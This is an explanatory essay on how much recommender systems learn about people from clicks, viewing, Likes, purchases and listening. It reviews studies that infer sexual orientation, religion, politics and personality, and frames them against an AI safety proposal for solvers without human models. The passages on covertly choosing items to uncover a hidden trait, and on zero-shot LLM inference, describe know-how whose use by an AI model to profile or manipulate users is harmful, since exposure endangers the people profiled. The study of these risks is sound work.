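# What recommender systems show about how much people's choices reveal

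## How recommenders learn about users from clicks, skips and watch time

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show a particular person from a collection of films, songs, products or posts too large for anyone to browse. Streaming services, shops and social networks all use such systems. Some of the evidence they use is opinions that users volunteer, such as star ratings, but far more comes from what users do anyway, such as clicking, scrolling past, watching to the end or buying. How much does a system learn about people if its only evidence is which of its offerings they take?

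How much people's choices reveal matters to a proposal in AI safety. Some researchers would like to build a *solver*, an AI system that produces answers in a technical domain such as proofs, code or molecules, without a *human model*, meaning any internal representation that lets a system predict what people want, approve of or do. They want to leave this out because a system that cannot predict people would have difficulty manipulating them. But people use some of a solver's outputs and drop others. If the solver receives the log of those choices, its *adoption record*, it gets the same kind of data as a film service.

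*Explicit feedback* is a judgement that a person gives on purpose, such as a rating, a like or a press of "not interested". *Implicit feedback* is behaviour that a service records as a sign of preference without asking, such as clicks, skips, watch time and purchases. A *selection record* is the log of what a service offered a person and what that person took or passed over. Many real logs hold only what the person took, which causes problems. A *user embedding* is the list of numbers that a recommender learns from a user's selection record and uses to represent that user.

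### From a viewing log to a list of numbers

*Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) introduced the classic method for implicit feedback, built for a television service that had no way to ask its viewers anything. The paper starts with how a viewing log differs from a set of ratings. Someone who watched a show probably liked it, but someone who didn't watch may have disliked it, never heard of it, or been out that evening. Even a view or a purchase is unreliable evidence of liking, because people fall asleep in front of the screen and buy gifts. The amount of viewing is also a poor guide to how much someone likes a show, because a viewer may love a film and watch it once, and mildly enjoy a series and watch it every week. Repeated viewing mostly makes it more certain that the viewer likes the show at all.

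So the method splits each observation in two. Let rᵤᵢ be the number of times user u watched item i, with 0.7 for seventy per cent of one showing and 2 for two full viewings. The preference pᵤᵢ is 1 if rᵤᵢ is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence is

cᵤᵢ = 1 + α·rᵤᵢ

and α = 40 worked well in their experiments. One full viewing then carries a weight of 41 and two carry 81, while a blank cell carries a weight of 1. A blank therefore counts as feeble evidence of no interest, but there are a great many blanks.

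Next, every user gets a vector xᵤ and every item a vector yᵢ of the same length, typically between 20 and 200 numbers. The forecast of u's preference for i is the dot product xᵤ·yᵢ: multiply the matching entries and add up. Training looks for the vectors that minimise

Σᵤ,ᵢ cᵤᵢ(pᵤᵢ − xᵤ·yᵢ)² + λ(Σᵤ‖xᵤ‖² + Σᵢ‖yᵢ‖²)

The first sum covers every user-item pair, including those with no recorded interaction, and weights each error by the confidence. The second part penalises large vectors to keep the model from fitting the log too closely.

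Solving for all the vectors at once is awkward, but with the item vectors held fixed, finding each user's best vector is an ordinary weighted least-squares problem, which has an exact solution. The same holds for items when the user vectors are fixed. The algorithm alternates between the two, usually for about ten rounds. There can be billions of user-item pairs, but the sums over blanks are nearly the same for everyone, so the program computes the shared part once and corrects it only for the items each user watched. Running time then grows in proportion to the number of recorded viewings.

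This procedure doesn't use genre, age or any other description of a film or a person. A toy example shows what it produces without them. It has four viewers, five films, vectors of length two, and a λ close to zero. Each 1 in the log represents one full viewing, and the figures in brackets are the forecasts after training.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Film E | Learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
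| Ana | 1 (0.98) | 1 (1.00) | 0 (0.98) | 0 (0.00) | 0 (0.00) | (1, 0) |
| Ben | 0 (0.98) | 1 (1.00) | 1 (0.98) | 0 (0.00) | 0 (0.00) | (1, 0) |
| Cleo | 0 (0.00) | 0 (0.00) | 0 (0.00) | 1 (1.00) | 1 (1.00) | (0, 1) |
| Dev | 0 (0.00) | 0 (0.00) | 0 (0.00) | 1 (1.00) | 1 (1.00) | (0, 1) |

Films A and C have the vector (0.976, 0), film B has (1, 0), and D and E have (0, 1). Ana's first number is the weighted sum over the films she watched, 41 × 0.976 + 41 × 1, divided by the weighted sum of squares over films A, B and C, 41 × 0.976² + 41 × 1² + 1 × 0.976², which is about 1.

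Ana and Ben watched three films between them and have one in common. The model gives them the same position, though nobody labelled either of them, because two numbers per person are too few to give everyone a separate direction. Ana and Ben would need separate directions to match her blank for film C and his blank for film A exactly. That would use up both dimensions and leave Cleo and Dev's four viewings unexplained. Each of those viewings would add 41 to the loss, for a total of 164, whereas putting Ana and Ben together adds about 2. The shared position leads the model to predict that Ana will like film C, which she has never watched, and making such predictions is the purpose of a recommender.

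Suppose a fifth viewer has watched only film C. With the film vectors held fixed, the same formula places this viewer at (0.98, 0), right next to Ana. The two have no films in common, but Ben's viewing record connects them.

Rotating every vector in the example by the same angle would leave all the forecasts unchanged, so a single number in an embedding need not mean anything. The information is in who is near whom. But anyone who learns a fact about Ana, such as her age, has some reason to guess the same about Ben if that fact correlates with taste in films. *Trait inference* is estimating a fact about a person from a selection record that does not state it, and it can start when the fact is known for only a minority of people.

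Hu and colleagues tested this on four weeks of channel changes from about 300,000 set-top boxes, covering some 17,000 programmes. For each box, they ranked every programme and checked where those it played the following week fell in the ranking. They left out shows the box had already played, because those are easy to predict. A random ordering would put the watched programmes halfway down the list on average. Ranking by popularity put them 16.46 per cent of the way down, and ranking with vectors of 200 numbers put them at 8.35 per cent. Most of the improvement over chance therefore comes from popularity, which requires no knowledge of the individual. Personalisation roughly halves the remaining distance from the top of the list.

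Separating preference from confidence improved the results. With 100 numbers per vector, a model that treated raw viewing counts as preferences scored 13.40 per cent (lower is better), one that used only the zeros and ones scored 10.49, and the full version scored 8.56.

The system did not learn everything from the log. The engineers knew that people leave the television on, so they wrote a rule that halves the weight of the third show after a channel change and cuts that of the fifth by about 99 per cent. More viewing also did not bring better forecasts, except for boxes with almost no history. Hu and colleagues suspected that several people were watching the busiest sets, in which case one vector represented a whole household.

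### Why yes-or-no answers are enough

A table with nearly all its cells empty, and only ones and zeros in the rest, can reveal a lot about users' tastes if those tastes share a few dimensions. Mathematically, the table of true preferences then has low rank, which means that every user's row is a mixture of the same few patterns. With a million users and 10,000 items, the table has ten billion cells, but if twenty patterns generate it, about 20 million numbers describe it completely, or 0.2 per cent of the number of cells. Each response from any user then helps to estimate patterns that all the users share.

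Davenport, Plan and colleagues (2012), in *1-Bit Matrix Completion*, turned this into a theorem for one-bit answers. Let M be the unknown table of likings, with d₁ users and d₂ items. They assume the following:

- Every entry of M lies between −b and b, so no single liking is enormous.
- M has rank r or comes close to it. Precisely, its singular values, which measure the strength of its independent patterns, add up to at most b√(r·d₁·d₂).
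- Chance alone decides which cells anyone gets to observe, n of them on average, with every cell equally likely.
- Each observed answer is a "yes" with probability f(Mᵤᵢ) and otherwise a "no", where f is a known smooth curve with no flat stretch between −b and b. The logistic curve qualifies.

The estimate is the table that makes the observed answers most probable, among all tables that meet the first two conditions. Once n is at least (d₁ + d₂)·log(d₁d₂), then with a probability that approaches 1 as the table grows,

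mean squared error per cell ≤ K·√( r(d₁ + d₂) / n )

K depends on b and the curve f, not on the size of the table. Quadrupling the number of answers halves the bound. The quantity r(d₁ + d₂) is roughly the count of free numbers in the table, so the number of answers needed grows with the number of users plus the number of items, while the number of cells grows with their product.

The theorem depends on people being somewhat inconsistent. If viewers always said yes to everything they liked even slightly and no to everything else, a faint liking and a passion would produce the same answer, and very different tables of preferences would fit the same data, even with every cell filled. With some randomness, a faint liking sometimes comes out as a no, so across many similar viewers and similar films, the share of noes indicates how strong the liking is. When the randomness is comparable in size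 to the likings, Davenport and colleagues write, "almost nothing is lost by quantizing to a single bit". In their test on film ratings, their method used only a high-or-low version of each rating, yet predicted better than standard matrix completion using the full one-to-five scale.

Real logs break two of these assumptions. The observed cells are not random, because the recommender chooses what to show, and this skews the clicks. Many logs also record only positive responses, since a blank can mean that the person never came across the item. In addition, the bound is an average over the whole table, so the estimate can be far off for a few unusual people. The theorem therefore explains why sparse one-bit data can be enough, but it cannot establish what a particular service has learned about a particular user.

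### Models that read the history itself

Matrix factorisation represents a person's history as a row of totals. This loses the order of events and, unless an engineer encodes it in the totals, the difference between a like and a reply. Newer recommenders pass the sequence of actions to a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models.

The best public example is the "For You" feed of X, formerly Twitter. In January 2026 X (2026) published code for Phoenix, the component that finds and ranks the feed's posts. Phoenix uses a transformer adapted from Grok-1, a language model made by X's sister company, and works in two stages. In the retrieval stage, one network turns the user's features and engagement history into a vector called a user embedding, another turns each post into a vector of the same length, and the program fetches the posts whose vectors have the largest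 dot products with the user's. Hu and colleagues also selected items by dot product, but Phoenix computes the user's vector from the history, so a new action can change it without retraining.

In the ranking stage, the transformer takes in an embedding for the user, the user's past actions and a batch of candidate posts. Each past action includes the post, its author, what the user did and which part of the app it happened in. A mask stops the candidates from influencing one another, so each post's score depends only on the user and the post. For each candidate, the network estimates the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, repost it, click on it, and so on. In *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the software developer nisalrenuja (2026) found room for up to 128 past actions and 22 predicted signals in the updated code of May 2026. Two of the signals are continuous measures of time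 spent, and another, "not dwelled", is a prediction that the user will scroll straight past.

In the notes to that release, X (2026) says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is a quantity that a programmer thinks is relevant and computes in advance, such as how often a user has replied to a given author. The statement looks about right for the relevance model, but plenty of human judgement remains in the system around it. The notes also list filters for old posts, duplicates, muted words and blocked authors, as well as one rule that marks down repeated posts by the same author and another that adjusts posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

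A fuller release on 13 August 2026 gave the numbers for these rules. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian trade-press article, lists a multiplier of 0.75 for accounts the user does not follow, a halving for each further post by the same author down to a floor of 0.25, and a boost for little-known authors. It also gives the weights used to combine the forecasts into one score. A like counts 0.5, a reply 5, copying a post's link 20, pressing "not interested" −43.2 and reporting the post −234. Each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability that the viewer will take that action, and X explained that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 10 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.01 per cent chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.02.

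X also steps in when the learned model misses something its staff care about. In July 2026 its head of product, Nikita Bier, said that the algorithm had ignored whether two users follow each other, and that X had changed it to show mutual followers more of each other's posts, according to the Chinese news report *X平台官宣调整推荐算法* (IT之家, 2026). *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, by the programmer Aras, describes a step in the released code that attaches a guess at the viewer's gender, with a confidence score, to the feed request. The code does not show what happens to the guess afterwards.

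X's engineers removed hand-made features from the model's inputs, so they no longer choose how to describe people and posts to it. The model still predicts what a particular person will do, across about twenty kinds of action. Those predictions are a human model in the ordinary sense, though a narrow one. X then uses hand-set weights to decide what to do with the predictions.

It is harder to tell what the live version encodes about real users. The January release did not include trained weights or training data, as the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) pointed out. X added a miniature trained model in May and training code in August, but that code runs on synthetic data. Outsiders can therefore study how the system works in some detail, but they can't see the embeddings of real users.

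### How long the record is

A short-video feed gives a better record of viewers' choices than television did. Videos play automatically, one after another, and a viewer can't dismiss one without seeing at least a moment of it, so every video shown gets some response, measured in seconds. This partly solves the problem Hu and colleagues had with television data, where they could not tell a rejected programme from an unnoticed one. A skip is still ambiguous, but the log records that the video was on the person's screen.

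The amount of viewing data has also grown. For *SILC*, a study of how networks could deliver short videos more cheaply, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) collected the TikTok histories of 100 volunteers, who each downloaded their history from the app and donated it for 15 dollars. The donors saw an average of 332 videos a day. The median history contained 46,600 different videos, and the histories covered between 170 and 450 days. By comparison, the set-top boxes of 2008 each logged about 107 programmes over four weeks, or fewer than four a day, often for a whole household.

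These donors are not a representative sample of the public. The researchers used posters and social media to recruit people who used TikTok regularly. Sixty per cent were between 18 and 24, two thirds were women, and 72 per cent lived in North America. Occasional users will have much shorter records, but even a record a tenth as long would hold several thousand responses, while the largest embedding that Hu and colleagues tried has 200 numbers. Phoenix's published code has room for 128 past actions, which a user acting at the donors' pace would fill in less than half a day.

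## Studies that predict private traits from records of choices

Several thousand responses to short videos are plenty for learning a person's taste in them. Researchers can also test whether such records reveal the person's age, politics or sexual orientation, and nearly all of them have used the same method. They collect selection records from a group of people and learn each person's trait from another source, usually a questionnaire or a profile the person filled in. They train a classifier, a program that learns to sort people into groups, on most of the sample. Then they use it to predict the trait for the rest and check the predictions.

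Researchers test the program on people left out of its training because a program that can draw on tens of thousands of pages or products will always find some combination that happens to fit the people it was trained on. In the most common method, ten-fold cross-validation, they split the sample into ten parts and train the program ten times, each time leaving out a different part and predicting the traits of the people in it.

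In *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, Hinds and Joinson (2018) counted 327 studies that inferred a demographic trait from online traces. Of these, 241 inferred gender and 157 inferred age, partly because a series of yearly workshops set those two as competition tasks. Only seven covered sexual orientation, eight religion and nine health. These are *sensitive traits*, meaning that the law protects them or that their exposure can harm the person. Most of the gender studies used text that people had written. Very few used records of choices: three used data from the music service Last.fm, two from the film-rating site MovieLens and two from Facebook Likes.

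### What Facebook Likes gave away

Facebook users could "Like" the page of a band, a brand, a film or a joke, and in 2013 these Likes were public by default. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) analysed the Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, who had joined through a Facebook app that offered psychological tests. The researchers built a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell held a one if the volunteer had Liked that page and a zero otherwise. About ten million cells, or 0.3 per cent, held a one.

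They then shrank each row to 100 numbers by singular-value decomposition, a close relative of the matrix factorisation that Hu and colleagues used on television viewing. The 100 numbers are effectively a user embedding, computed without any information about age or politics. Only the last step used the known traits. In that step, they fitted a regression that weighted the 100 numbers so that their sum predicted a trait, such as whether the volunteer was a man or a woman. For a few traits that not many volunteers had reported, the researchers used 30 numbers.

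For traits with two values, they measured success by the *AUC*, the chance that the classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Trait | AUC | How the researchers knew the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| African American or Caucasian | 0.95 | They looked at profile pictures |
| Man or woman | 0.93 | Facebook profile |
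| Gay or straight, men | 0.88 | "Interested in" field of the profile |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 | Facebook profile |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 | Facebook profile |
| Gay or straight, women | 0.75 | "Interested in" field of the profile |
| Single or not; use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes | 0.65 to 0.73 | Profile or survey |
| Parents together until the volunteer was 21 | 0.60 | Survey |

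For traits measured on a scale, they reported the correlation between the predicted and actual values, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. It was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion, 0.39 for intelligence and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. When people take the openness questionnaire twice, their two scores correlate at only about 0.50, so the prediction for openness came close to the questionnaire's own consistency. For the other psychological traits, the correlations were roughly half as high as those between repeated tests.

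The predictions rarely relied on likes that stated the trait outright. Fewer than 5 per cent of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page. The classifier had to combine many likes of popular pages, such as those of Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*, each of which was only moderately indicative. Avoiding the obvious pages is therefore poor protection. Some of the associations had no obvious explanation. For example, liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence. A regression can use an unexplained association as long as the difference in frequency also holds among people who were not in the data used to fit it.

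Kosinski and colleagues also tested how many Likes the method needs. They took 500 users with at least 300 Likes each and predicted gender, age and openness from random subsets of one Like, two Likes and so on up to 300. Predictions from a single random Like were better than guessing. Each further Like improved accuracy, but by less and less, as one would expect if later Likes mostly repeat the information in earlier ones. The median volunteer in the whole study had 68 Likes.

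### What an AUC of 0.88 means for one person

The paper's abstract reports that the program correctly distinguished gay men from straight men "in 88% of cases". This figure is an AUC, which measures how often the program rates the gay man as more likely to be gay when it compares one gay man with one straight man. Many readers have mistaken numbers like this for the share of people whom the program labels correctly. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (2025), for instance, describes research on Facebook Likes as predicting traits from age to parental separation with 85 to 95 per cent accuracy, though the AUC for parental separation was 0.60. Someone who wants to infer a trait from a log has one person to classify rather than such a pair, and how far they should believe the classifier depends on the *base rate*, which is how common the trait is.

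If the scores of gay men and straight men follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUC of 0.88 means that their averages are about 1.66 standard deviations apart. With a cut-off halfway between the averages, the classifier flags 80 per cent of the gay men (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 80 per cent of the straight men unflagged (its specificity). In this sample, 4.3 per cent of the men declared an interest only in men. At that rate, a group of 10,000 men would include 430 gay men and 9,570 straight men, and the classifier would flag 344 of the gay men and 1,914 of the straight men. About 15 per cent of the men it flagged would be gay.

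A stricter cut-off makes the flag more reliable but misses more people. The same assumptions give these results for 10,000 men:

| Straight men correctly passed over | Men flagged | Gay men among them | Share of flags that are right | Gay men missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,258 | 344 | 15% | 86 |
| 95% | 697 | 218 | 31% | 212 |
| 99% | 205 | 109 | 53% | 321 |

With gender, where the two groups are about equal in size, a classifier with an AUC of 0.88 would be right about 80 per cent of the people it flags. For a rare trait, a classifier with the same AUC would be right about a much smaller share of the people it flags.

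How much this matters depends on how the guess is used. Reaching a group in which the trait is three and a half times as common as usual is valuable to an advertiser, who loses little from the wrong guesses. In a country that punishes homosexuality, a 15 per cent chance of being gay may be enough to draw attention to a man, and the 1,914 straight men in the example face the same danger. Kosinski and colleagues warned that such predictions could threaten a person's freedom or life even when they are wrong.

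### Purchases and listening, which nobody meant as a statement

A Like is explicit feedback, and friends can see it. Results from Likes therefore don't show how much a person reveals by skipping a song or buying groceries. Psychologists call deliberate signals of who one is *identity claims*, and the traces people leave without meaning to *behavioural residues*. Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire (2019), in *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?*, saw reasons to expect either kind to be more revealing. People have less reason to try to impress others through their spending, since hardly anyone else reads their bank statements. But identity claims reflect how people see themselves, which is also what a personality questionnaire records.

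The researchers worked with a British app that shows all of a customer's bank accounts and credit cards in one place. They sent its customers a short questionnaire, and 2,193 people completed it and let them link the answers to a year of transactions, two million in total. The researchers then trained a classifier on the share of each person's spending that went to each of 279 categories, such as flights or furniture, and to each of 34 groups of merchants that tend to appear together, such as coffee chains. Using shares instead of amounts kept the predictions from simply reflecting who was rich. The classifier was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data.

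The average correlation for the five standard personality traits was 0.15, and the lowest was 0.12, for openness. Correlations were higher for narrower traits with an obvious link to money. Materialism had a correlation of 0.33, and the average for materialism and self-control was 0.30. The correlations are low partly because the questionnaire measured five traits with ten questions. A standard correction for this measurement error raises the five-trait average from 0.15 to 0.21 and the figure for materialism from 0.33 to 0.42. As with Likes, more data helped only slightly. The average across all seven traits was 0.15 with one month of spending and 0.19 with six.

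Purchases predicted personality less accurately than Likes did, and about as accurately as musical taste or the pictures people favour on a photo site. The gap between purchases and Likes was clear when Gladstone and colleagues compared their results with earlier ones. This fits the idea that residues reveal less than claims, but doesn't prove it, because the studies used different people and questionnaires. Much of a bank statement also consists of rent, bills and things for the children, so one record mixes the wants of several people, as the records from the busiest television sets did.

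A simpler explanation for any such result is that the program infers a person's age and sex and predicts the other traits from those. In the spending study, age and gender alone predicted the traits with an average correlation of 0.11, against 0.19 for spending, and they predicted agreeableness better than spending did. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) tested this explanation more stringently with 2,623 American Facebook users. Likes alone predicted income with a correlation of 0.27. Adding Likes to age, gender and ethnicity raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.32, but adding them to a fuller set of facts that also included education, industry and the average income of the person's zip code left it unchanged at 0.42.

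Likes would add almost nothing to a lender's estimate of its customers' incomes if the lender already knew where they live and what they studied. This is probably because Likes contain much of the same information, so a recommender that has never asked for these facts can infer some of them from its users' Likes.

Music is the best-studied kind of record that consists mainly of implicit feedback. Researchers have used Last.fm histories to predict age, gender and nationality, according to the review *From Beats to Breaches* (2026). *Just the Way You Are* (Anderson, Gil and colleagues, 2021) used much richer data from 5,808 Spotify users, who played 17.6 million songs over three months, totaling 662,000 hours, or about 33 songs per person per day. It reports that their listening predicted the five personality traits with "moderate to high accuracy". Several of the researchers worked for Spotify,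 and one, Clay Gibson, told the company's advertising site that Spotify could use its listening measures to try to predict "stable, off-app, external traits".

The 211 inputs to the Spotify models included demographic measures as well as moods, genres and habits, so listening does not account for all of the accuracy. Emotional stability and conscientiousness had the strongest links, according to GDN Online's *Music linked to personality*. Both traits tend to rise with age in the general population, so age probably accounts for some of the result. Nave, Minxha and colleagues (2018), in *Musical Preferences Predict Personality*, predicted personality from people's reactions to unfamiliar music and found that openness and extraversion stood out instead. Those predictions went beyond what demographics could explain, and Likes for musical artists gave similar results in a second sample of almost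 22,000 people. However, the reactions and the Likes were both judgements that people gave on purpose.

In *Deep Beats, Deep Thoughts?*, Sust, Bergmann and colleagues (2026) used an app to record every song German volunteers played on their phones for five months. They tried to predict the volunteers' scores on an intelligence test, taken on the phone, only from how much they listened, what the songs sounded like and what words the lyrics contained. A linear model's predictions had a median correlation of 0.00 with the scores. A random forest reached 0.10, but its typical error was about as large as if it had predicted the average score for everyone. Even this weak correlation may come from age, since older volunteers scored lower on the test and also listened to different music.

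The German result doesn't refute Spotify's, because it concerns a different trait, and the same researchers note that earlier work predicted openness better from listening. The sample was also small, at 185 people, and the records were thin. The average volunteer played 696 songs in five months, fewer than five a day, because the app recorded plays on only one phone, while a streaming service records everything its customer plays on any device. Outside researchers therefore tend to understate what a company could infer from its own logs. Spotify's inputs make its result an overestimate if it is read as a measure of what listening alone reveals.

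Mental health was just as weakly related to people's listening records. *Static and Dynamic Measures of Active Music Listening* (2020) compared people at risk of depression with others and found no significant difference in the average qualities of the songs they played. Measures of how listening changed over time had correlations of around 0.1 with scores on a distress questionnaire.

A correlation can be converted into a measure similar to an AUC, which is easier to picture. If the predicted and actual values follow bell curves, the chance that a program puts two random people in the right order is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. As with an AUC, guessing scores 50 per cent.

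| Record | Study | People | Trait | Correlation | Two people in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | Kosinski and colleagues | 52,700 | Age | 0.75 | 77% |
| Likes | Kosinski and colleagues | 54,373 | Openness | 0.43 | 64% |
| Likes | Matz and colleagues | 2,623 | Income | 0.27 | 59% |
| Purchases | Gladstone and colleagues | 2,193 | Materialism | 0.33 | 61% |
| Purchases | Gladstone and colleagues | 2,193 | Five personality traits, average | 0.15 | 55% |
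| Songs played on a phone | Sust and colleagues | 185 | Intelligence | 0.10 | 53% |

The effects in the bottom rows are real, but they predict any one person's traits poorly. Spending and listening carry information about personality, but most of what makes people differ on a personality test is either missing from these records or not in a form the methods could find.

### Learning faster by choosing what to show

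In all these studies, the classifier used only the choices people happened to make. A recommender decides what to offer, so it can pick the items that will draw the most informative answers. Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013) worked out in *Recommending with an Agenda* how a service could use this to learn a trait that a user prefers to keep private. They call a trait with two values, such as gender or party, a *type*.

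They start from the matrix factorisation in common use and add one number per film and type:

rating = u·v + z + noise

Here u·v is the match between the user's vector and the film's vector, as before, and z is the film's average bonus or penalty among people of the user's type. The service learns these numbers from users who have disclosed their type. When a new user arrives who has not, the service goes through four steps:

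1. For each film the user has not yet rated, it works out which ratings the user might give and how likely each one is, considering the answers so far.
2. For each of these possible ratings, it computes how unsure it would still be about the user's type, and takes the average.
3. It asks the user to rate the film with the lowest average.
4. It updates its guess and repeats, until it is confident enough.

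A simplified case shows why the choice of films matters so much. Suppose that men and women are equally common, that individual ratings vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of one star, and that a person's ratings of different films are independent. If the two groups differ by half a star on each film, 20 ratings identify the user's gender correctly 87 per cent of the time. If they differ by a tenth of a star, 20 ratings give 59 per cent accuracy, and reaching 87 per cent takes 500. The number of ratings needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the inverse square of the gap. Real ratings are not independent, because a person's opinions of two romantic comedies tend to be similar, and the method of Bhagat and colleagues corrects for this.

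They tried it on a million MovieLens ratings by 6,000 people, 5.6 million ratings from another film site, Flixster, and the ratings that 992 Americans gave to 50 television shows. With ten questions, accuracy was between 3 and 20 per cent higher than with the other methods they tested, depending on the data. With 20 films, the method came reasonably close to standard classifiers that used each user's entire history. The best AUC for those classifiers was 0.87 for gender and 0.91 for age group on MovieLens, and 0.78 for party on the television data. A fixed list that began with the films on which the groups differed most did about as well as the adaptive method for gender on MovieLens and for party.

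The user would have trouble noticing the hidden aim, because services routinely ask newcomers to rate a few titles. The ratings gathered with that aim also gave recommendations about as good as those based on ratings of randomly chosen films.

This was a simulation with explicit ratings. The program could ask only about films that the person had already rated, because the other answers were unknown. A video feed can show someone a video and time the response, so the same method should work there, though with noisier answers. Bhagat and colleagues also assumed that the service is trying to learn the trait. A recommender trained only to get clicks doesn't choose videos for what they reveal about a user's politics, so it would learn such things more slowly, as a by-product. Finding out whether trained recommenders do learn them requires inspecting their embeddings.

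### Who takes part, and what counts as the truth

Every study of this kind depends on people who agree to share their records. For *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), researchers invited 1,590 people who had already answered a survey to donate their TikTok histories. Of these, 430 signed up, but 203 of them then stopped responding, probably because of worries about privacy. At most 227 remained, or one in seven of those invited. The people who guard their privacy most carefully are therefore largely missing from the evidence on how well researchers can infer private traits, and they may also behave differently online.

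Researchers also exclude some participants deliberately. Matz and colleagues started with 7,180 respondents and dropped 1,580 who had fewer than ten Likes or had written fewer than 500 words, so the reported accuracy applies to people who use Facebook often. After removing careless answers, Sust and colleagues had intelligence scores for 380 people, but about half of them had never played music on their phones.

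The labels used to test these predictions can also be wrong. Kosinski and colleagues counted a man as gay if his profile stated an interest only in men, so a gay man who hid this by listing an interest in women was labeled straight. The classifier learned what openly gay men like, and nobody knows how well that applies to men who conceal their orientation, who are the ones exposure could harm. Some men it predicted were gay but who were labeled straight may also have been gay. The first problem could make the AUC overstate how well the classifier identifies gay men in general, and the second could make it understate this, but the AUC alone doesn't show either effect.

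An average over a whole sample can also hide large differences between groups within it. Gladstone and colleagues checked for such differences and found that age, salary and total spending did not significantly affect how well they could predict someone's traits, and that people from deprived areas were only slightly harder to predict. A recent study of viewing histories shows that this result does not extend to other methods.

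### Guessing without labelled examples

The usual study design needs data on hundreds or thousands of people whose trait is already known. This used to limit who could make such inferences, because a company with a log of choices but no profiles had nothing to train a classifier on. Large language models have weakened this limit because they were trained on a lot of text about what different kinds of people watch.

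In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) gave the freely available model Llama 3.3 the YouTube viewing histories of 212 people in India and asked it to predict each person's gender, age bracket, religion, education, income and vote in the 2024 election. The model had no labelled examples to learn from. The researchers repeated the test with the people's Google searches, their YouTube searches, and their ChatGPT conversations without the messages in which users described themselves. They scored the predictions with weighted F1, which combines the share of each group's members that the model identifies with the share of its predictions for that group that are correct, then averages across groups in proportion to their size. A perfect score is 1.

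From viewing data alone, the model scored 0.86 on gender. Always answering "man" would have scored 0.74, because 174 of the 212 people were men. The model correctly identified 18 of the 38 women and misclassified 7 men as women, so its plain accuracy was 87 per cent, against 82 per cent for always answering "man". It scored 0.72 on religion, where always answering "Hindu" would have scored 0.71, because four-fifths of the sample was Hindu, roughly the same share as in India. It scored 0.39 on age and identified none of the 18 people aged 45 or over. Its lowest score was 0.29, on voting preference.

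The same people's YouTube searches predicted all six traits better than their viewing did, with the largest gaps in score for voting (0.43 against 0.29) and religion (0.83 against 0.72). A search for a prayer by name is stronger evidence about a person than a video that started by itself or that a relative chose on a shared account. Unlike the comparison between spending and Likes, this one used the same people and the same method, and it also suggests that passive behaviour reveals less per person than deliberate acts do.

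The researchers found stereotypes in the model's explanations of its guesses about the ChatGPT logs. The model treated questions about Linux, engineering or finance as signs that the user was a man, and an interest in modern software as a sign that the user was young. In the larger sample of 1,057 people from four countries who had donated such logs, it misclassified 165 of 360 women as men and 56 of 697 men as women. It still scored higher than a conventional classifier that Zaman and Garimella had trained on labelled examples from the same sample, with 0.76 against 0.64 on gender and 0.51 against 0.48 on age. A service without user profiles can now make a rough guess about each of its users, but the guess is most likely to be wrong for people who don't fit the stereotypes.

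## Traits found inside trained recommenders and in the lists they show

Researchers built the classifiers specifically to guess gender or religion from Likes and viewing histories. A recommender is instead trained to predict what a person will choose next. In the experiments below, it never receives anyone's gender or age, except where researchers add them in order to hide them. It may still come to represent such traits, because men and women, or 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds, tend to choose different things.

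### Reading a trait out of the embeddings

Researchers check for this by *probing*. They train a recommender as usual, then freeze it so it can't change. They take the embeddings of users whose gender they know, train a small classifier (the probe) to predict gender from the embedding alone, and test it on other users. If the probe does better than guessing, the embeddings contain information about gender.

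Guessing has to be defined carefully when one group is larger than the other. Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022), in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, probed a recommender trained on MovieLens-1M, the film ratings that Bhagat and colleagues had also used. They kept only which films each person had rated, not the scores. Their recommender, MultVAE, is a neural network that compresses each person's list of films into a short vector and then tries to reconstruct the list from it.

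The probe got the gender of 69.2 per cent of users right, recognising roughly 67 per cent of the men and 74 per cent of the women. The average of those two shares, called *balanced accuracy*, was 0.707 on the film data. Always answering "man" would be right for 71.7 per cent of users, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5. The researchers had repeated women's records in the training data until the sexes were equal in number, so favouring "man" would not have improved the probe's accuracy in training. On the listening records of about 20,000 Last.fm users, who had not rated anything, the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.717.

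*RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in three other kinds of recommender: one based on matrix factorisation, one on an ordinary neural network and one on a graph of users and items. On MovieLens-1M, balanced accuracy was between 0.70 and 0.75 for gender, and between 0.57 and 0.62 for three age groups, where guessing gives 0.33. For gender, a single-layer classifier, which can only draw a flat boundary through the embeddings, scored 0.749, nearly as well as a two-layer one at 0.754.

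The embeddings probably contain slightly less information about gender than the logs they came from. Bhagat and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.87 with whole rating histories, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.79 if the scores follow bell curves. The comparison is rough because their classifiers also used the ratings themselves.

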